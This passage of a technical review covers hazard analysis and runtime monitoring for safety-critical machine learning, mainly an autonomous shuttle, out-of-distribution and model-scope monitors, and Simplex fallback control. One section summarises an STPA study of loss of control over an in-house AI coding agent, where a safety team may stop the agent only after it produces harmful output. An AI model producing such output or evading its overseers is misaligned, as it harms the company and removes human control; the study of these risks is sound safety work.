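*STPA-driven Multilevel Runtime Monitoring for In-time Hazard Detection* (Gautham, Bakirtzis and colleagues, 2022) applies a similar method to a simulated car with automatic emergency braking. A radar and a camera estimate the distance and relative speed of the most important object ahead. The braking controller first warns the driver, then brakes partially in two stages, and finally brakes fully. It also sends a status signal to the speed controller, which should then release the throttle.

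The analysis produced a partial list of 15 unsafe control actions. The team used the possible causes of some of these actions to derive properties for monitors at several points in the car. One property requires a nonzero status signal whenever the car slows by more than a set amount. Another limits the time between successive data packets on the car's internal network.

The team then injected faults to simulate two scenarios. In the first, a fault corrupted the status signal, so the speed controller kept the throttle open while the brakes were on. The gap to the object ahead shrank to 1.9 metres after 4 seconds, below the safe minimum of 2.4 metres. A monitor at the braking controller detected the fault well before the gap became unsafe. Monitors at the speed controller and on the network detected nothing, because the speed controller responded correctly to the false signal and the network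 delivered it normally.

In the other simulation, a malicious device sent sporadic messages over the network, which delayed the distance and speed data. The network monitor detected this first. A monitor at the braking controller detected the effect later, when the car was not slowing down as it should have been.

These results show that engineers can turn a hazard analysis into working checks, and that a check close to the cause can give an earlier warning. They don't show how many hazards such monitors would miss. Gautham and colleagues chose the injected faults from the same analysis that produced the monitors, and did not report detection rates or false alarms. A check on the gap itself would have covered both faults and any unlisted cause with the same effect, but raised the alarm later, so designers may want both kinds of check.

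Later work on STPA has concentrated on making the fourth step easier to review. Thomas's 2023 slides recommend starting with a few broad scenarios, looking for solutions at that level, and adding detail only where analysts find none. For the shuttle, one broad scenario could be "the computer has the wrong distance", and a rule that compares the laser scanner with the radar might deal with a dozen detailed causes. *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025) sets out a formal structure for scenarios and lists finding gaps among its goals. Reviewers can then see whether a branch is empty, but they can still miss scenarios if the first, broad division is incomplete.

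### Known and unknown scenarios

ISO 21448, the road vehicle standard on harm that occurs without a malfunction, sorts scenarios by whether engineers know about them and whether the vehicle handles them safely.

| | Safe | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Area 1: a cyclist overtakes, and tests show that the shuttle keeps its distance. | Area 2: low sun blinds the camera, and the shuttle has no rule for it yet. |
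| Unknown | Area 4: nobody has considered a horse-drawn carriage, but the shuttle would stop for it. | Area 3: nobody has considered a live cable across the street, and the shuttle would drive into it. |

Engineers shrink the known unsafe area by adding rules, retraining the model or restricting where the vehicle operates. To shrink the unknown unsafe area, they first have to discover what is in it. According to *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios*, the standard requires engineers to verify the vehicle's behaviour in known scenarios, search for unknown ones through tests such as randomised simulation, and show that the remaining risk is acceptable.

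No specific rule or test covers a scenario in the unknown unsafe area, so the shuttle is safe there only if a more general rule happens to apply. The project's records don't show these scenarios either, so two teams with equally long lists and equally good test results could have missed very different numbers of them.

A listed scenario may still contain unknown dangers. Engineers can describe a scenario in words ("a pedestrian steps out from behind a van"), as ranges of values (speeds from 5 to 30 km/h, gaps from 1 to 10 metres), or as one specific case. A scenario with ten parameters and ten possible values for each has 10 billion specific cases. Simulating them all at one per second would take more than 300 years.

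*Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) criticises industry standards for concentrating on specifically identified hazards and for relying on assumptions from human-supervised vehicles. A human driver handles many events that the carmaker never listed. Without a driver, the vehicle must handle them, and the list of possible events on public roads has no natural end.

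### Shrinking the world

Designers can narrow the operational design domain (ODD) to reduce the number of situations the system will meet, instead of lengthening the list. The shuttle's ODD excludes darkness, so its designers don't need to show that the driving model recognises pedestrians by headlight. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, explain that the chosen domain largely determines the hazards, and that a narrower one makes assurance easier.

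They also suggest dividing the domain into "micro-ODDs", each with its own simple, well-assured guard. In dense traffic, a forward radar could trigger emergency braking. On a highway, cameras with conventional image processing could look further ahead, and the guard could slow the vehicle. A guard for one setting can be less crude than a guard for every setting, so it should cause fewer false alarms. However, the system then needs a new component to recognise the current setting and select the right guard.

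An ODD removes a scenario only if the system stays inside the ODD. The shuttle's input monitor must detect dusk or standing water while the shuttle is running, and the shuttle must then reach a safe state. Crossing the ODD's boundary also creates scenarios that belong on the list, such as dusk falling while the shuttle is full of passengers and halfway across a bridge.

An ODD also restricts only the conditions that somebody thought to name. A live cable can fall across a mapped street in daylight while the shuttle is travelling at 20 km/h, and none of the shuttle's four restrictions excludes this. The designers could add "no objects on the road", but then the shuttle would hardly run. Physical separation helps most. On a fenced track, the shuttle would meet far fewer kinds of event, but it would no longer serve the town's streets.

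### Estimating the unseen

Records of past events give some information about the events that are missing. Suppose the shuttle's operator logs every event to which the shuttle had to react and sorts the events into types, such as "dog in the road" or "van reversing". The Good-Turing estimate, which Alan Turing devised during his wartime codebreaking and the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953, gives the chance that the next event is of an unseen type:

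chance of an unseen type ≈ number of types seen exactly once / number of events

If 30 types appear exactly once among 10,000 events, the estimated chance that the next event is a new type is 30/10,000, or 0.3 percent. In a service with 100 events a day, a new type would appear about every three days.

If an event chosen at random from the 10,000 in the log had come last, it would have been the first of its type only if that type appears nowhere else in the log. This is true of 30 events, or 0.3%. If future events come from the same source as past ones, the next event should have about a 0.3% chance of being a new type.

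If type *i* has probability *pᵢ* at each event, the expected number of types seen exactly once in *n* events is the sum of *npᵢ*(1 − *pᵢ*)ⁿ⁻¹ over all types. Dividing by *n* gives the sum of *pᵢ*(1 − *pᵢ*)ⁿ⁻¹, which is the probability that an event belongs to a type absent from *n* − 1 other events. For a large log, this is almost the same as the probability for *n* other events.

The estimate depends on several assumptions:

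- The logged events are independent draws from one unchanging source. A snowstorm breaks this assumption, because it produces many related events in one day.
- The next events come from the same source. A log from a dry summer gives no estimate for winter, a new route or a new version of the driving model that gets into different situations.
- The sensors and the people who sort the log notice every event and classify it correctly. A hazard that the shuttle passed without reacting to it never enters the count.
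- The team has settled what counts as a type. If every obstruction is "an object in the lane", there may be no types that appear once. If the colour of each object matters, nearly every event is unique and the estimate approaches 100 percent.

The last assumption is the hardest to meet. Koopman, in *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, asks whether a child in a yellow raincoat and red boots, surrounded by reflected red lights, is an edge case for a driverless taxi. The unusual colours make no difference to a person, but they may change how a learned model responds. For a list of rules, a sensible choice is to count two events as the same type if the same rule handles both correctly. The estimate then measures how often events occur that no rule has yet handled.

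Even if all the assumptions hold, 30 is a small count, so the true figure could easily be 0.2 or 0.4 percent. The estimate also does not measure severity. If one in a thousand events of unseen types were fatal, there would be 3 deaths per million events, but that fraction cannot be estimated from the log because it contains no events of those types.

### Why fixing failures may not be enough

Developers often let an autonomous vehicle drive until it fails, fix the cause, and repeat. In *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing*, Koopman (2018) argues that this cycle may never make a vehicle acceptably safe if surprises have a heavy-tailed distribution, meaning that a large share of surprises come from very many types that are each rare.

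Two imaginary towns show the difference. In both, a shuttle meets a surprise about once in 100 hours of driving. The first town has 10 types of surprise, each occurring once in 1,000 hours, and the second has 10,000 types, each occurring once in a million hours. Suppose a fleet drives 10,000 hours in each town, and engineers then fix every type it has met.

In the town with 10 types, each type has probably appeared several times, and fixing them ends the surprises. In the town with 10,000 types, the fleet has met about 100 surprises, nearly all of them different. Fixing those leaves around 9,900 types, so the rate of surprises falls by only 1 percent. Halving the rate would take almost 700,000 hours. The Good-Turing estimate of the chance that the next surprise will be new is close to zero in the first town and about 99 percent in the second.

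Real roads probably combine the two patterns. Progress is rapid at first, while fixes address the common types of hazardous scenario, and then slows. The remaining types become more visible as the fleet grows. In *Internal Concerns at Uber Before March Fatal Crash*, a message to an engineering mailing list, Squair (2018) relays Koopman's point that very rare events will show up when a company puts many more vehicles on the road.

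Koopman's argument depends on how heavy the tail is, which nobody has established for a particular vehicle and town. Recent experience with Waymo's driverless taxis fits the argument to some extent. In 2026 Waymo recalled 3,871 vehicles after reports of cars entering closed freeway construction zones, according to Skeptic's *Driverless Cars and Human Error*. The 13 incidents caused no crashes or injuries. Noema's *Why We Demand Perfect Machines Yet Tolerate Human Carnage* describes another fleet-wide software update after an empty car drove into high water in San Antonio. These cases show that uncommon situations still cause trouble in a mature service, but floods and roadworks are foreseeable, so the cases are not evidence that nobody had listed them.

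If the tail is heavy, specific rules will always lag behind events. Koopman concludes that vehicles must cope with novelty and detect when they face a surprise, so that they can remain safe while uncertain. In *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, he adds that people who assist vehicles remotely may have to handle many such cases, and that companies need to take the effectiveness of this help more seriously.

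### Generating scenarios with language models

Language models can be used to search for missing scenarios with little effort. *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* tested this on a simulated robot that had to visit numbered tiles around a circular room without hitting obstacles. The robot had learned to navigate by trial and error and sensed its surroundings with seven laser beams.

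One language model wrote the room layouts and another criticised them. After the first model revised a layout, the robot attempted it 50 times in simulation. If the robot succeeded in 45 or fewer attempts, collided more than 24 times in total or visited less than three quarters of the tiles on average, the system produced more layouts like it. Otherwise, it tried to produce layouts different from the earlier ones. The system ran on a laptop.

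The researchers compared 512 of the language model's layouts with 512 from each of two random generators. The robot completed 82 percent of its attempts in one random generator's layouts and about 80 percent in the other's. It completed fewer in the language model's layouts and had more collisions. The worst layout placed a dense cluster of obstacles near the robot's starting point. In 50 attempts at this layout, the robot collided 89 times, ran out of time 15 times and went to a wrong tile 7 times.

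However, the language model searched a smaller part of the possible space. It tended to place obstacles along the eight main compass directions and usually used 10 obstacles and 20 tiles, the largest numbers allowed. Some of its layouts exceeded the obstacle limit. The random generators varied both numbers, so part of the difference may come from fuller rooms rather than a better search. The York researchers recommend using random generation for breadth and the language model for difficult cases. They acknowledge that their framework has no absolute measure of coverage. The obstacles did not move, and the researchers did not test a physical robot.

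A team cannot apply the Good-Turing estimate to scenarios produced in this way, because a language model does not generate them at the frequencies found in real traffic. The number of types that appear only once in its outputs therefore does not indicate how often the shuttle will meet something new. The scenarios can still help the team identify unknown dangers, but not estimate how many remain.

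*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) proposes using large pretrained models in hazard analysis to help write specifications, generate test scenarios and identify missing assumptions. It calls for independent checks of the outputs wherever engineers can formally state what correct means. The paper is a research agenda, so it is not yet known how much this assistance would improve coverage.

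### When the system has no fixed purpose

The shuttle's hazards are comparatively easy to foresee because it has a single function. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that analysts can predict the hazards of such a system from its function and surroundings. For a general-purpose system such as a large language model, they would have to consider everything people might ask of it and everywhere people might use it. Restricting a system's function removes some hazards. For example, a medical advice service need not let users ask its underlying model about chemical weapons. For the hazards that remain, Bloomfield and Rushby suggest imagining an incompetent or malicious person in the system's place.

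*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* applies STPA to an AI agent that writes code inside the company that develops it. The control structure consists of a safety and security team, a software engineer and the agent, which together act on the company's code. As in the shuttle example, one unsafe control action is a late shutdown, in which the safety team stops the agent only after it has produced harmful output. The team may have received the warning late, or its approval procedure may have delayed the decision.

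The resulting list is much less settled than the shuttle's. The researchers expect that other analysts working from the same sources would draw different control structures and identify different sets of hazards. They used a language model to suggest causes for each unsafe control action, and they describe the results as candidates, not a complete list. They do not rank the hazards because they have no operational data on frequency or severity. There is also no record of catastrophic losses of control from which to estimate what is missing.

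*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) provides questions that help analysts look for causes specific to AI. Its framework covers a simple control loop but does not yet fully address systems with several AI agents or systems that modify their own training. The researchers leave open whether it would apply to artificial general intelligence.

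A list for such a system can also become outdated quickly. When a company replaces the model behind its coding agent, the agent's behaviour may change immediately, while the monitors remain calibrated to the old model. The shuttle's designers would have the same problem after updating their driving model, but the streets, the brakes and the ways a vehicle can injure someone would stay the same.

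## What can be checked on a system's inputs?

An input monitor has to recognise a hazardous scenario from sensor data. Sometimes one comparison is enough, such as when a shuttle has a top speed of 30 km/h but its wheel sensor reports 400 km/h. It is much harder to tell that the driving model is about to overlook a pedestrian in an ordinary-looking image. Engineers can write exact rules for the easy cases but depend on statistics for the hard ones.

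### Plausibility checks

The simplest monitors apply rules to individual readings. A format check confirms that a message has the expected fields and a recent timestamp. A range check confirms that the value is physically possible. A rate-of-change check divides the difference between two readings by the time between them. If the shuttle's measured speed jumps from 20 to 28 km/h in a tenth of a second, the implied acceleration is 22 metres per second squared, more than twice that of free fall, so at least one of the readings is wrong.

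*Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* describes an input guard with rules that a domain expert writes by hand. The rules check for missing values, wrong formats and flat lines, which are signals that have stopped varying. A flat-line rule would catch a frozen laser scanner, because real measurements fluctuate slightly. The shuttle can also check the scanner's readings against its own motion. At 8 metres per second and ten scans a second, the distance to a parked van ahead should shrink by 0.8 metres per scan.

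Rate limits are risky when the measured quantity can really change suddenly. When a pedestrian steps out from behind a van, the distance to the nearest obstacle may drop from 30 metres to 6 between two scans. A filter that discards sudden jumps as noise would discard the reading that shows the pedestrian. A looser filter lets false spikes through, as happened before Qantas Flight 72 pitched down in 2008.

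For the shuttle, plausibility checks mainly support the rule about a vehicle braking hard ahead, which depends on correct gap and speed measurements. They cannot catch a wrong value that looks reasonable, such as a gap that the scanner always overstates by half a metre.

### Comparing redundant sensors

A second sensor can expose such errors. If the radar and the laser scanner disagree about the gap by more than their combined tolerance, at least one of them is wrong. Two sensors don't show which one, so the shuttle has to assume the shorter gap. With three sensors, the monitor can take the middle value or a majority vote.

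The voting rule determines which kind of error is more likely. Suppose three gas sensors fail independently, and each misses a leak one time in 1,000 and raises a false alarm equally often. If any one sensor can trigger a shutdown, the system misses a leak only when all three sensors miss it, which happens once in a billion leaks, but false alarms rise to about 3 in 1,000. If two sensors must agree, misses and false alarms both fall to about 3 in a million. In the hydrogen system, either a single sensor or a voting group can trigger the emergency shutdown.

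These figures would be wrong if sensors failed from a common cause, as when low sun blinds two cameras that face the same way. The shuttle should therefore compare different kinds of sensor. If the radar and laser detect a solid object where the driving model detects clear road, the monitor can flag the camera input as suspect.

Such comparisons work for distances and speeds but less well for identifying objects. Radar can measure how far away an object is, but it may not distinguish a child from a bollard. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) point out in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* that complex vision tasks have no straightforward alternative to neural networks that could serve as an independent check. Engineers then have to assess the image itself or how the network responds to it.

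### Three sets of inputs

Dario and colleagues organise these judgements around three sets of inputs. The first contains every input within the ODD, the second contains in-distribution inputs, which resemble the training data, and the third, the model scope, contains the inputs that this particular model handles correctly. Developers usually collect training data to represent the ODD, so the framework places the in-distribution set inside it. The model scope overlaps the in-distribution set but does not match it. Each mismatch between the sets calls for a different monitor.

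| Monitor | What it computes | What it should reject | Shuttle scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| ODD | Whether measured conditions satisfy written rules | Inputs from outside the operating conditions | Water floods the road ahead |
| Out-of-distribution | How unusual the input is compared with the training data | Inputs inside the ODD that are unlike the training data | Low sun blinds a camera |
| Model-scope | Whether the model's internal values or outputs resemble those behind its correct answers | Familiar inputs that the model gets wrong | The model overlooks a pedestrian beside a parked van |

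ODD monitors usually need more than camera data. The shuttle can check its position against the map, its speed against the limit, and the daylight with a light sensor. Engineers can verify and certify these rules because people wrote them down. The flood rule is harder to enforce because it requires a reliable measurement of standing water. Some conditions are also hard to translate into image data. Drivers know what "daylight" means, but no definite range of pixel values corresponds to it.

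Out-of-distribution monitors detect two kinds of change. In a covariate shift, familiar things look different, as in glare or fog. In a semantic shift, the scene contains something new, such as a horse-drawn carriage that appears in no training image. Simple statistics can reveal glare, but detecting the carriage requires interpreting what the image shows.

Many methods called out-of-distribution detectors read the monitored model's internal values or outputs. Dario and colleagues classify these as model-scope monitors. Their alarms do not distinguish between an unusual input and a normal one that the model misinterpreted.

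### Setting a threshold

Dario and colleagues built a density-based detector, which estimates how common a measured value was in the training data. It reduces an image to four numbers: brightness, saturation, entropy (how varied the pixel values are) and the amount of edges. The following example illustrates the procedure using only brightness, with invented figures for the shuttle's camera.

1. The designers compute the average brightness of each training image, from 0 for black to 1 for white. Suppose these values have a mean *m* of 0.5 and a standard deviation *s* of 0.1.
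2. They fit a beta distribution, a curve for quantities between 0 and 1 whose shape depends on two parameters, *a* and *b*. The sum *a* + *b* equals *m*(1 − *m*)/*s*² − 1, which is 0.25/0.01 − 1 = 24. Because the mean is 0.5, *a* and *b* are both 12.
3. They decide what share of ordinary images to give up at each end of the curve. For 1 percent, the limits are about 0.27 and 0.73.
4. While the shuttle runs, the monitor computes the brightness of each new image and rejects the image if the value lies outside the limits.

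If glare turns half of an average image white, the brightness rises to 0.75 and the monitor rejects the image. If the designers had excluded only 0.1 percent at each end, the limits would be about 0.21 and 0.79, and the image would pass. Glare that covers a tenth of the image raises the brightness only to 0.55, so the image passes under either pair of limits, even though the glare could hide a pedestrian.

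The stricter threshold also rejects 2 percent of ordinary images, which is 720 an hour from a camera that takes ten images a second. Using all four properties could raise the share to 8 percent. The designers could make the monitor wait for six rejected images in a row before acting, but it would then act half a second later, and at 8 metres per second the shuttle covers 4 metres in that time.

### Monitoring the model's own response

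A model-scope monitor examines a network's internal computations or its outputs. One design, the box-abstraction monitor, records the network's internal values when it answers correctly in training. It groups similar records and stores the lowest and highest of each internal value in a group. These ranges form a box. For example, suppose one group of correct pedestrian detections has one internal value between 2 and 5 and another between 1 and 3. The monitor would reject a new detection with the values 4 and 6, unless it fell inside another box.

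The training records should leave out the model's mistakes, because these would stretch the boxes. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) measured the effect in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*. One of their networks misclassified 127 of its 50,000 training images. Removing such images before fitting a box monitor raised the average share of model errors it caught from 75 to 77 percent, while the share of its rejections that were justified stayed at about 68 percent.

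Other model-scope monitors reject answers that have low confidence scores or that several networks disagree on. Some check consistency over time, for instance by flagging a pedestrian who vanishes from one image and reappears in the next.

A monitor that inspects individual detections cannot catch a pedestrian the model overlooks entirely, because there is no detection to inspect. If a model detects no runway in a landing image, that suggests an error, because every landing image should contain one. But most street images contain nobody stepping off the pavement, so the absence of a pedestrian detection doesn't suggest that the model missed someone.

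### The runway experiment

Dario and colleagues tested one monitor of each type on a network that finds the runway in images taken during a landing approach. An aircraft could use the runway's position in the image to work out its own position. They used only the synthetic images from LARD, a public dataset of landing images. The synthetic images came from Google Earth Studio.

The ODD required clear daylight, no fog or rain, a fully visible runway with distinctive markings, and an aircraft inside a defined approach cone. The cone ran from 0.08 to 3 nautical miles before the runway, with limits on the aircraft's path, roll, pitch and yaw. Of the 12,212 training images, 7,868 (about 64 percent) met the cone's limits, and the researchers discarded the rest. They trained a small object detector, YOLOv5-n, on 6,410 images of 22 runways and validated it on 1,458 images of 5 other runways.

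The operational design domain (ODD) monitor checked the aircraft's position and angles against the cone. It could not check the weather because the dataset has no weather records. The out-of-distribution monitor used the four image properties, and the model-scope monitor used boxes around values from the network's last layer before its output. Each image went through the three monitors in that order, and the network ran just before the last one.

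The main test set contained 2,212 images of 79 new runways. The researchers counted the network as wrong on an image if it missed the runway or marked a false one. A marked box counted as correct only if its overlap with the true box was at least 70 percent of the area the two boxes covered together. By this strict measure, the network was wrong on 20.2 percent of the images.

Three metrics measure a monitor's effect, each as a share of all images. Safety gain is the share that the network got wrong and the monitor rejected. Residual hazard is the share that the network got wrong and the monitor accepted. Availability cost is the share that the network got right but the monitor rejected. The last column below is the residual hazard divided by the share of images the monitor accepted.

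| Monitors | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost | Errors among accepted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 20.2% | 0% | 20.2% |
| ODD | 4.6% | 15.6% | 15.9% | 19.6% |
| Out-of-distribution | 4.1% | 16.1% | 15.0% | 19.9% |
| Model-scope | 4.0% | 16.2% | 6.6% | 18.1% |
| ODD + out-of-distribution | 7.4% | 12.7% | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| ODD + model-scope | 7.4% | 12.7% | 20.3% | 17.6% |
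| Out-of-distribution + model-scope | 7.1% | 13.1% | 20.2% | 18.0% |
| All three | 9.7% | 10.5% | 31.1% | 17.7% |

Together, the monitors caught almost half of the network's errors, about twice as many as any one of them alone. Dario and colleagues conclude that the three types complement each other. The separate gains add up to 12.7 percent, but the combined gain is 9.7 percent, so the gains overlapped somewhat.

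However, the combination rejected 41 percent of all images. Rejecting that many at random would have produced a safety gain of about 8.2 percent, not far below the combination's 9.7 percent. The last column shows the same weakness, since the model was still wrong on 17.7 percent of the accepted images. Only the model-scope monitor was clearly selective. The model was wrong on about 38 percent of the images this monitor rejected, compared with 22 percent for the ODD monitor and 21 percent for the out-of-distribution monitor.

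This comparison is somewhat unfair to the ODD monitor, which is meant to keep the network out of conditions it wasn't designed for. It counts the rejection of a correct answer outside the cone as lost availability, even though the rule requires that rejection.

In a second experiment, the researchers corrupted the test images with excess brightness, two kinds of blur, fog or random noise, each at three levels of severity. They left the aircraft's recorded position unchanged, so the ODD monitor could not have detected the corruption, and they tested only the other two monitors. These four cases show how much the results varied.

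| Corruption | Network wrong | Out-of-distribution: safety gain | Out-of-distribution: availability cost | Model-scope: safety gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light noise | 31.9% | 31.9% | 67.9% | 3.9% |
| Heavy noise | 81.6% | 81.6% | 18.4% | 4.7% |
| Heavy fog | 29.3% | 28.1% | 66.6% | 8.0% |
| Medium frosted blur | 38.6% | 6.0% | 13.4% | 6.2% |

Under noise, the out-of-distribution monitor caught every error because it rejected nearly every image. In heavy fog, it rejected about 95 percent of the images, although the network was right on 71 percent. It missed most errors under medium frosted blur, which apparently left the four image properties within their usual ranges. The model-scope monitor caught few errors in any of these cases. Dario and colleagues explain that this monitor relies on values from the network, which the corruption also disturbs, and they recommend filtering out unfamiliar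 images first.

They accept frequent rejection for corruptions that are rare in practice, but conclude that the availability achieved so far is too low for safety-critical use. The experiment used only synthetic images and one fairly simple monitor of each type, so better designs may perform better.

### Unfamiliar inputs and model errors

The out-of-distribution monitor had weak results on ordinary images because a model can be right about an unfamiliar input and wrong about a familiar one, and a better detector would not change that. Guérin and colleagues tested how much this matters by simulating a perfect detector. They paired each of three sets of ordinary images with nine sets of unfamiliar ones and used two types of network, for 54 test cases. The unfamiliar images showed new kinds of object, had altered brightness, blur or pixelation, or contained small changes designed to fool the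 network.

Because the researchers knew the origin of every image, they could reject all the unfamiliar ones and no others. When the unfamiliar images showed new kinds of object, which a classifier cannot label correctly, this perfect detector still missed more than 7 percent of the network's errors in most cases. It missed more for altered images and deliberate attacks, and it rejected many images that the network had classified correctly.

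The figure of 7 percent depends on how many unfamiliar images the test contains. Suppose a classifier is wrong on 6 percent of familiar images and on every unfamiliar one. In a test with 10,000 of each, it makes 600 errors on familiar images and 10,000 on unfamiliar ones, so a perfect detector of unfamiliar images misses about 6 percent of all errors. If only one image in 1,000 is unfamiliar, as might be the case in service, the classifier makes about 60,000 errors on familiar images and 1,000 on unfamiliar ones for every million images. The same detector then misses more than 98 percent of the errors.

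Deciding which inputs count as unfamiliar is also a matter of judgement. Guérin and colleagues brightened a set of photographs in steps, and a network's accuracy fell from 94 percent to 80, 55 and finally 38. No step marks the point at which the images stop resembling the training data. The researchers therefore recommend judging monitors by whether they reject wrong answers. This can change which monitor looks best. Of the six they compared, a box-based monitor was the most cautious at rejecting wrong answers but not at spotting unfamiliar images.

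Some errors on familiar inputs come from the model and some from the data. *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* (Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) divides a model's error rate into three parts. Suppose the shuttle's model is wrong on 6 percent of images, the same network with the best possible training would be wrong on 4 percent, and the best conceivable classifier would be wrong on 1 percent. Imperfect training then accounts for 2 percentage points and the network's design for 3. The last point, the Bayes error, remains because some images are ambiguous, such as a dark shape that could be a person or a post. More training cannot remove this error, but better data can, such as images from a sharper camera.

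Later work has adopted the proposal to judge monitors by errors. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024), a study of how to choose a monitor's threshold, defines a good monitor as one that rejects incorrect predictions and accepts correct ones, whether or not the inputs are familiar. Dario and colleagues keep both kinds of monitor but score them all by the network's errors. Scoring by errors requires test images with known correct answers, so it cannot measure performance in scenarios for which nobody has collected such images.

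### When unfamiliar inputs are detectable at all

The detectors described so far learn only from familiar data, because nobody has a representative sample of unfamiliar data. Fang, Li and colleagues (2022) studied when this can work in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* They consider a family of possible combinations of familiar and unfamiliar data. Detection is learnable for that family if one algorithm, given enough familiar examples, comes as close as desired to the best achievable detector for every combination. Detection is not learnable without conditions on the family.

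The extended version of the work, Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, traces the problem to overlap. Let *α* be the share of unfamiliar inputs in service. The detector's total error is

(1 − *α*) × error on familiar inputs + *α* × error on unfamiliar inputs

The training data contain no information about *α*, so the detector has to come close to the best possible result whatever *α* is. This is possible only if one detector can be nearly the best on familiar and unfamiliar inputs at once. Suppose that an almost white image can come from either group, because it may show a bright but ordinary morning or a failed lens. A detector can avoid all errors on familiar inputs by accepting everything, or all errors on unfamiliar inputs by rejecting everything, but no detector can avoid both kinds of error, because it has to either accept or reject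 the white image.

Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, proved that detection can be impossible even when familiar and unfamiliar inputs do not overlap and there is no limit on how many examples the algorithm can collect before stopping. Any finite set of examples leaves gaps, and unfamiliar inputs could lie in those gaps, arbitrarily close to familiar ones.

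Detection becomes learnable if a minimum distance *τ* separates every familiar input from every unfamiliar one. The detector can then accept any input within *τ* of a training example and reject the rest. It never accepts an unfamiliar input, because none lies that close to a familiar one, and it wrongly rejects fewer familiar inputs as more examples fill the gaps. If the familiar data also lie within a region of known size, the designers can calculate in advance how many examples are enough. That number may be enormous. If each of ten measurements has a range of ten times *τ*, dividing each range into steps of *τ* gives 10 billion cells, and an image has far more than ten pixels.

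Garov and Chaudhuri also found that detection is learnable without a minimum distance between the two groups if they don't overlap and the probabilities of either group vary smoothly enough. They suggest that existing detectors may do well on benchmarks because the data happen to have convenient properties. Fang and colleagues show that detection can succeed when unfamiliar images differ clearly from familiar ones in both content and style, and they advise against expecting one detector to work everywhere.

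If the sun almost completely whitens one of the shuttle's images, that image is probably far from anything in the training data. But deep and shallow floodwater can look almost the same, so a detector that measures distances between images may be unable to separate them. A dedicated depth measurement or a map of low-lying streets is more promising for the flood than a better image detector.

### What happens after a rejection

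A program that sorts photographs can set a rejected image aside, but the shuttle keeps moving whether or not it has a usable image. If glare blinds the camera while the shuttle is travelling at 8 metres per second, it takes about 2.5 seconds to stop. An aircraft on approach at 70 metres per second covers the last 3 nautical miles in about 80 seconds. The aircraft can probably do without a few isolated images, but fog may affect every image until touchdown, in which case the crew or another navigation system has to take over or abandon the landing.

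When the input monitor rejects an image, the system has to rely on its fallback, which is designed as part of the output policy. The more often the monitor rejects images, the more reliable the fallback has to be.

If the shuttle was obeying its speed cap when the glare began, it can stop within the distance its sensors had already found clear. But a pedestrian who steps out during the 2.5 seconds of braking appears only in the radar and laser data, and the shuttle may be unable to avoid them because it is already braking as hard as it can.

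## What can be checked on a system's outputs?

An output monitor only has to determine what a command would do and whether a safe alternative would still exist afterwards, regardless of why the AI component issued it. For a vehicle, this depends mostly on speeds, distances and brakes, and engineers can answer questions about these more reliably than questions about images.

### Fixed limits

The simplest output policy compares each command with a constant. Lui Sha's *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* gives the example of a pump that lets patients press a button for more morphine after surgery. Nobody can verify how the patient will behave, since they may be confused or in great pain, but the pump still has to be safe. If it delivers 1 milligram per press and then ignores further presses for ten minutes, the patient can't get more than about 6 milligrams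 an hour, however often they press.

This limit can be checked without knowing anything about the patient, so it doesn't account for the patient's condition. Six milligrams may be too much for someone whose breathing has already slowed.

The shuttle has a similar problem with steering. A vehicle travelling at speed *v* around a curve of radius *r* accelerates sideways at *v*²/*r*. At 8 metres per second, a curve with a 10-metre radius gives 6.4 metres per second squared, enough to throw standing passengers off their feet. At 3 metres per second, the same curve gives 0.9, which is harmless. A constant steering limit strict enough for the higher speed would keep the shuttle from turning into its depot, so the limit has to vary with speed. Most useful limits on a moving machine similarly depend on its state.

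### An untrusted controller and a simple one

Blocking a command does not determine what the machine should do instead. Sha's best-known solution is the Simplex architecture, which he described in a 2001 article. *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, a set of seminar slides by Foo, summarises that article. In Simplex, a complex, high-performance controller normally runs the machine. Decision logic switches to a simple, thoroughly verified fallback controller before the complex one can do damage.

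Sha arrived at this design by asking how to spend a limited development budget. In his model, a program's reliability is

*R* = e^(−*kCt*/*E*)

where *C* is the program's complexity, *E* the effort spent on it, *t* the running time and *k* a constant. Suppose one team with the whole budget produces a program that is 90 percent reliable. If three teams share the budget, each program is only about 73 percent reliable, and a majority vote among the three is right about 82 percent of the time. The vote makes matters worse even if the programs fail independently. But if a perfect test can pick out a correct result from any of the three, reliability rises to about 98 percent. Sha concedes that neither independence nor a perfect test is easy to achieve in practice. Still, the model shows why he put his effort into the check and a simple core instead of into more versions.

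For some tasks, a test can determine with certainty whether an output is correct. Sha gives the example of sorting a list. A fast but unverified program can only rearrange the items, not add, change or delete them. A short verified routine then checks the order in one pass. If the order is wrong or the program takes too long, a slow and simple program sorts the list instead, so the final list is correct whatever the fast program did.

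Steering commands can't be tested this way, because nobody can define the single correct steering angle. In Sha's solution, the decision logic rejects any command that might take the machine out of the region where the simple controller can still handle it, and accepts all others.

The Boeing 777 works on a similar principle. Its normal flight control software is complex and performs well over a wide range of conditions. The secondary controller uses control laws from the Boeing 747, which had been in service for over 25 years when Sha wrote. The normal controller should keep the aircraft within the conditions in which the secondary controller can stabilise it. Automatic ground collision avoidance also intervenes only when needed, pulling a fighter aircraft up when its pilot is about to hit the terrain.

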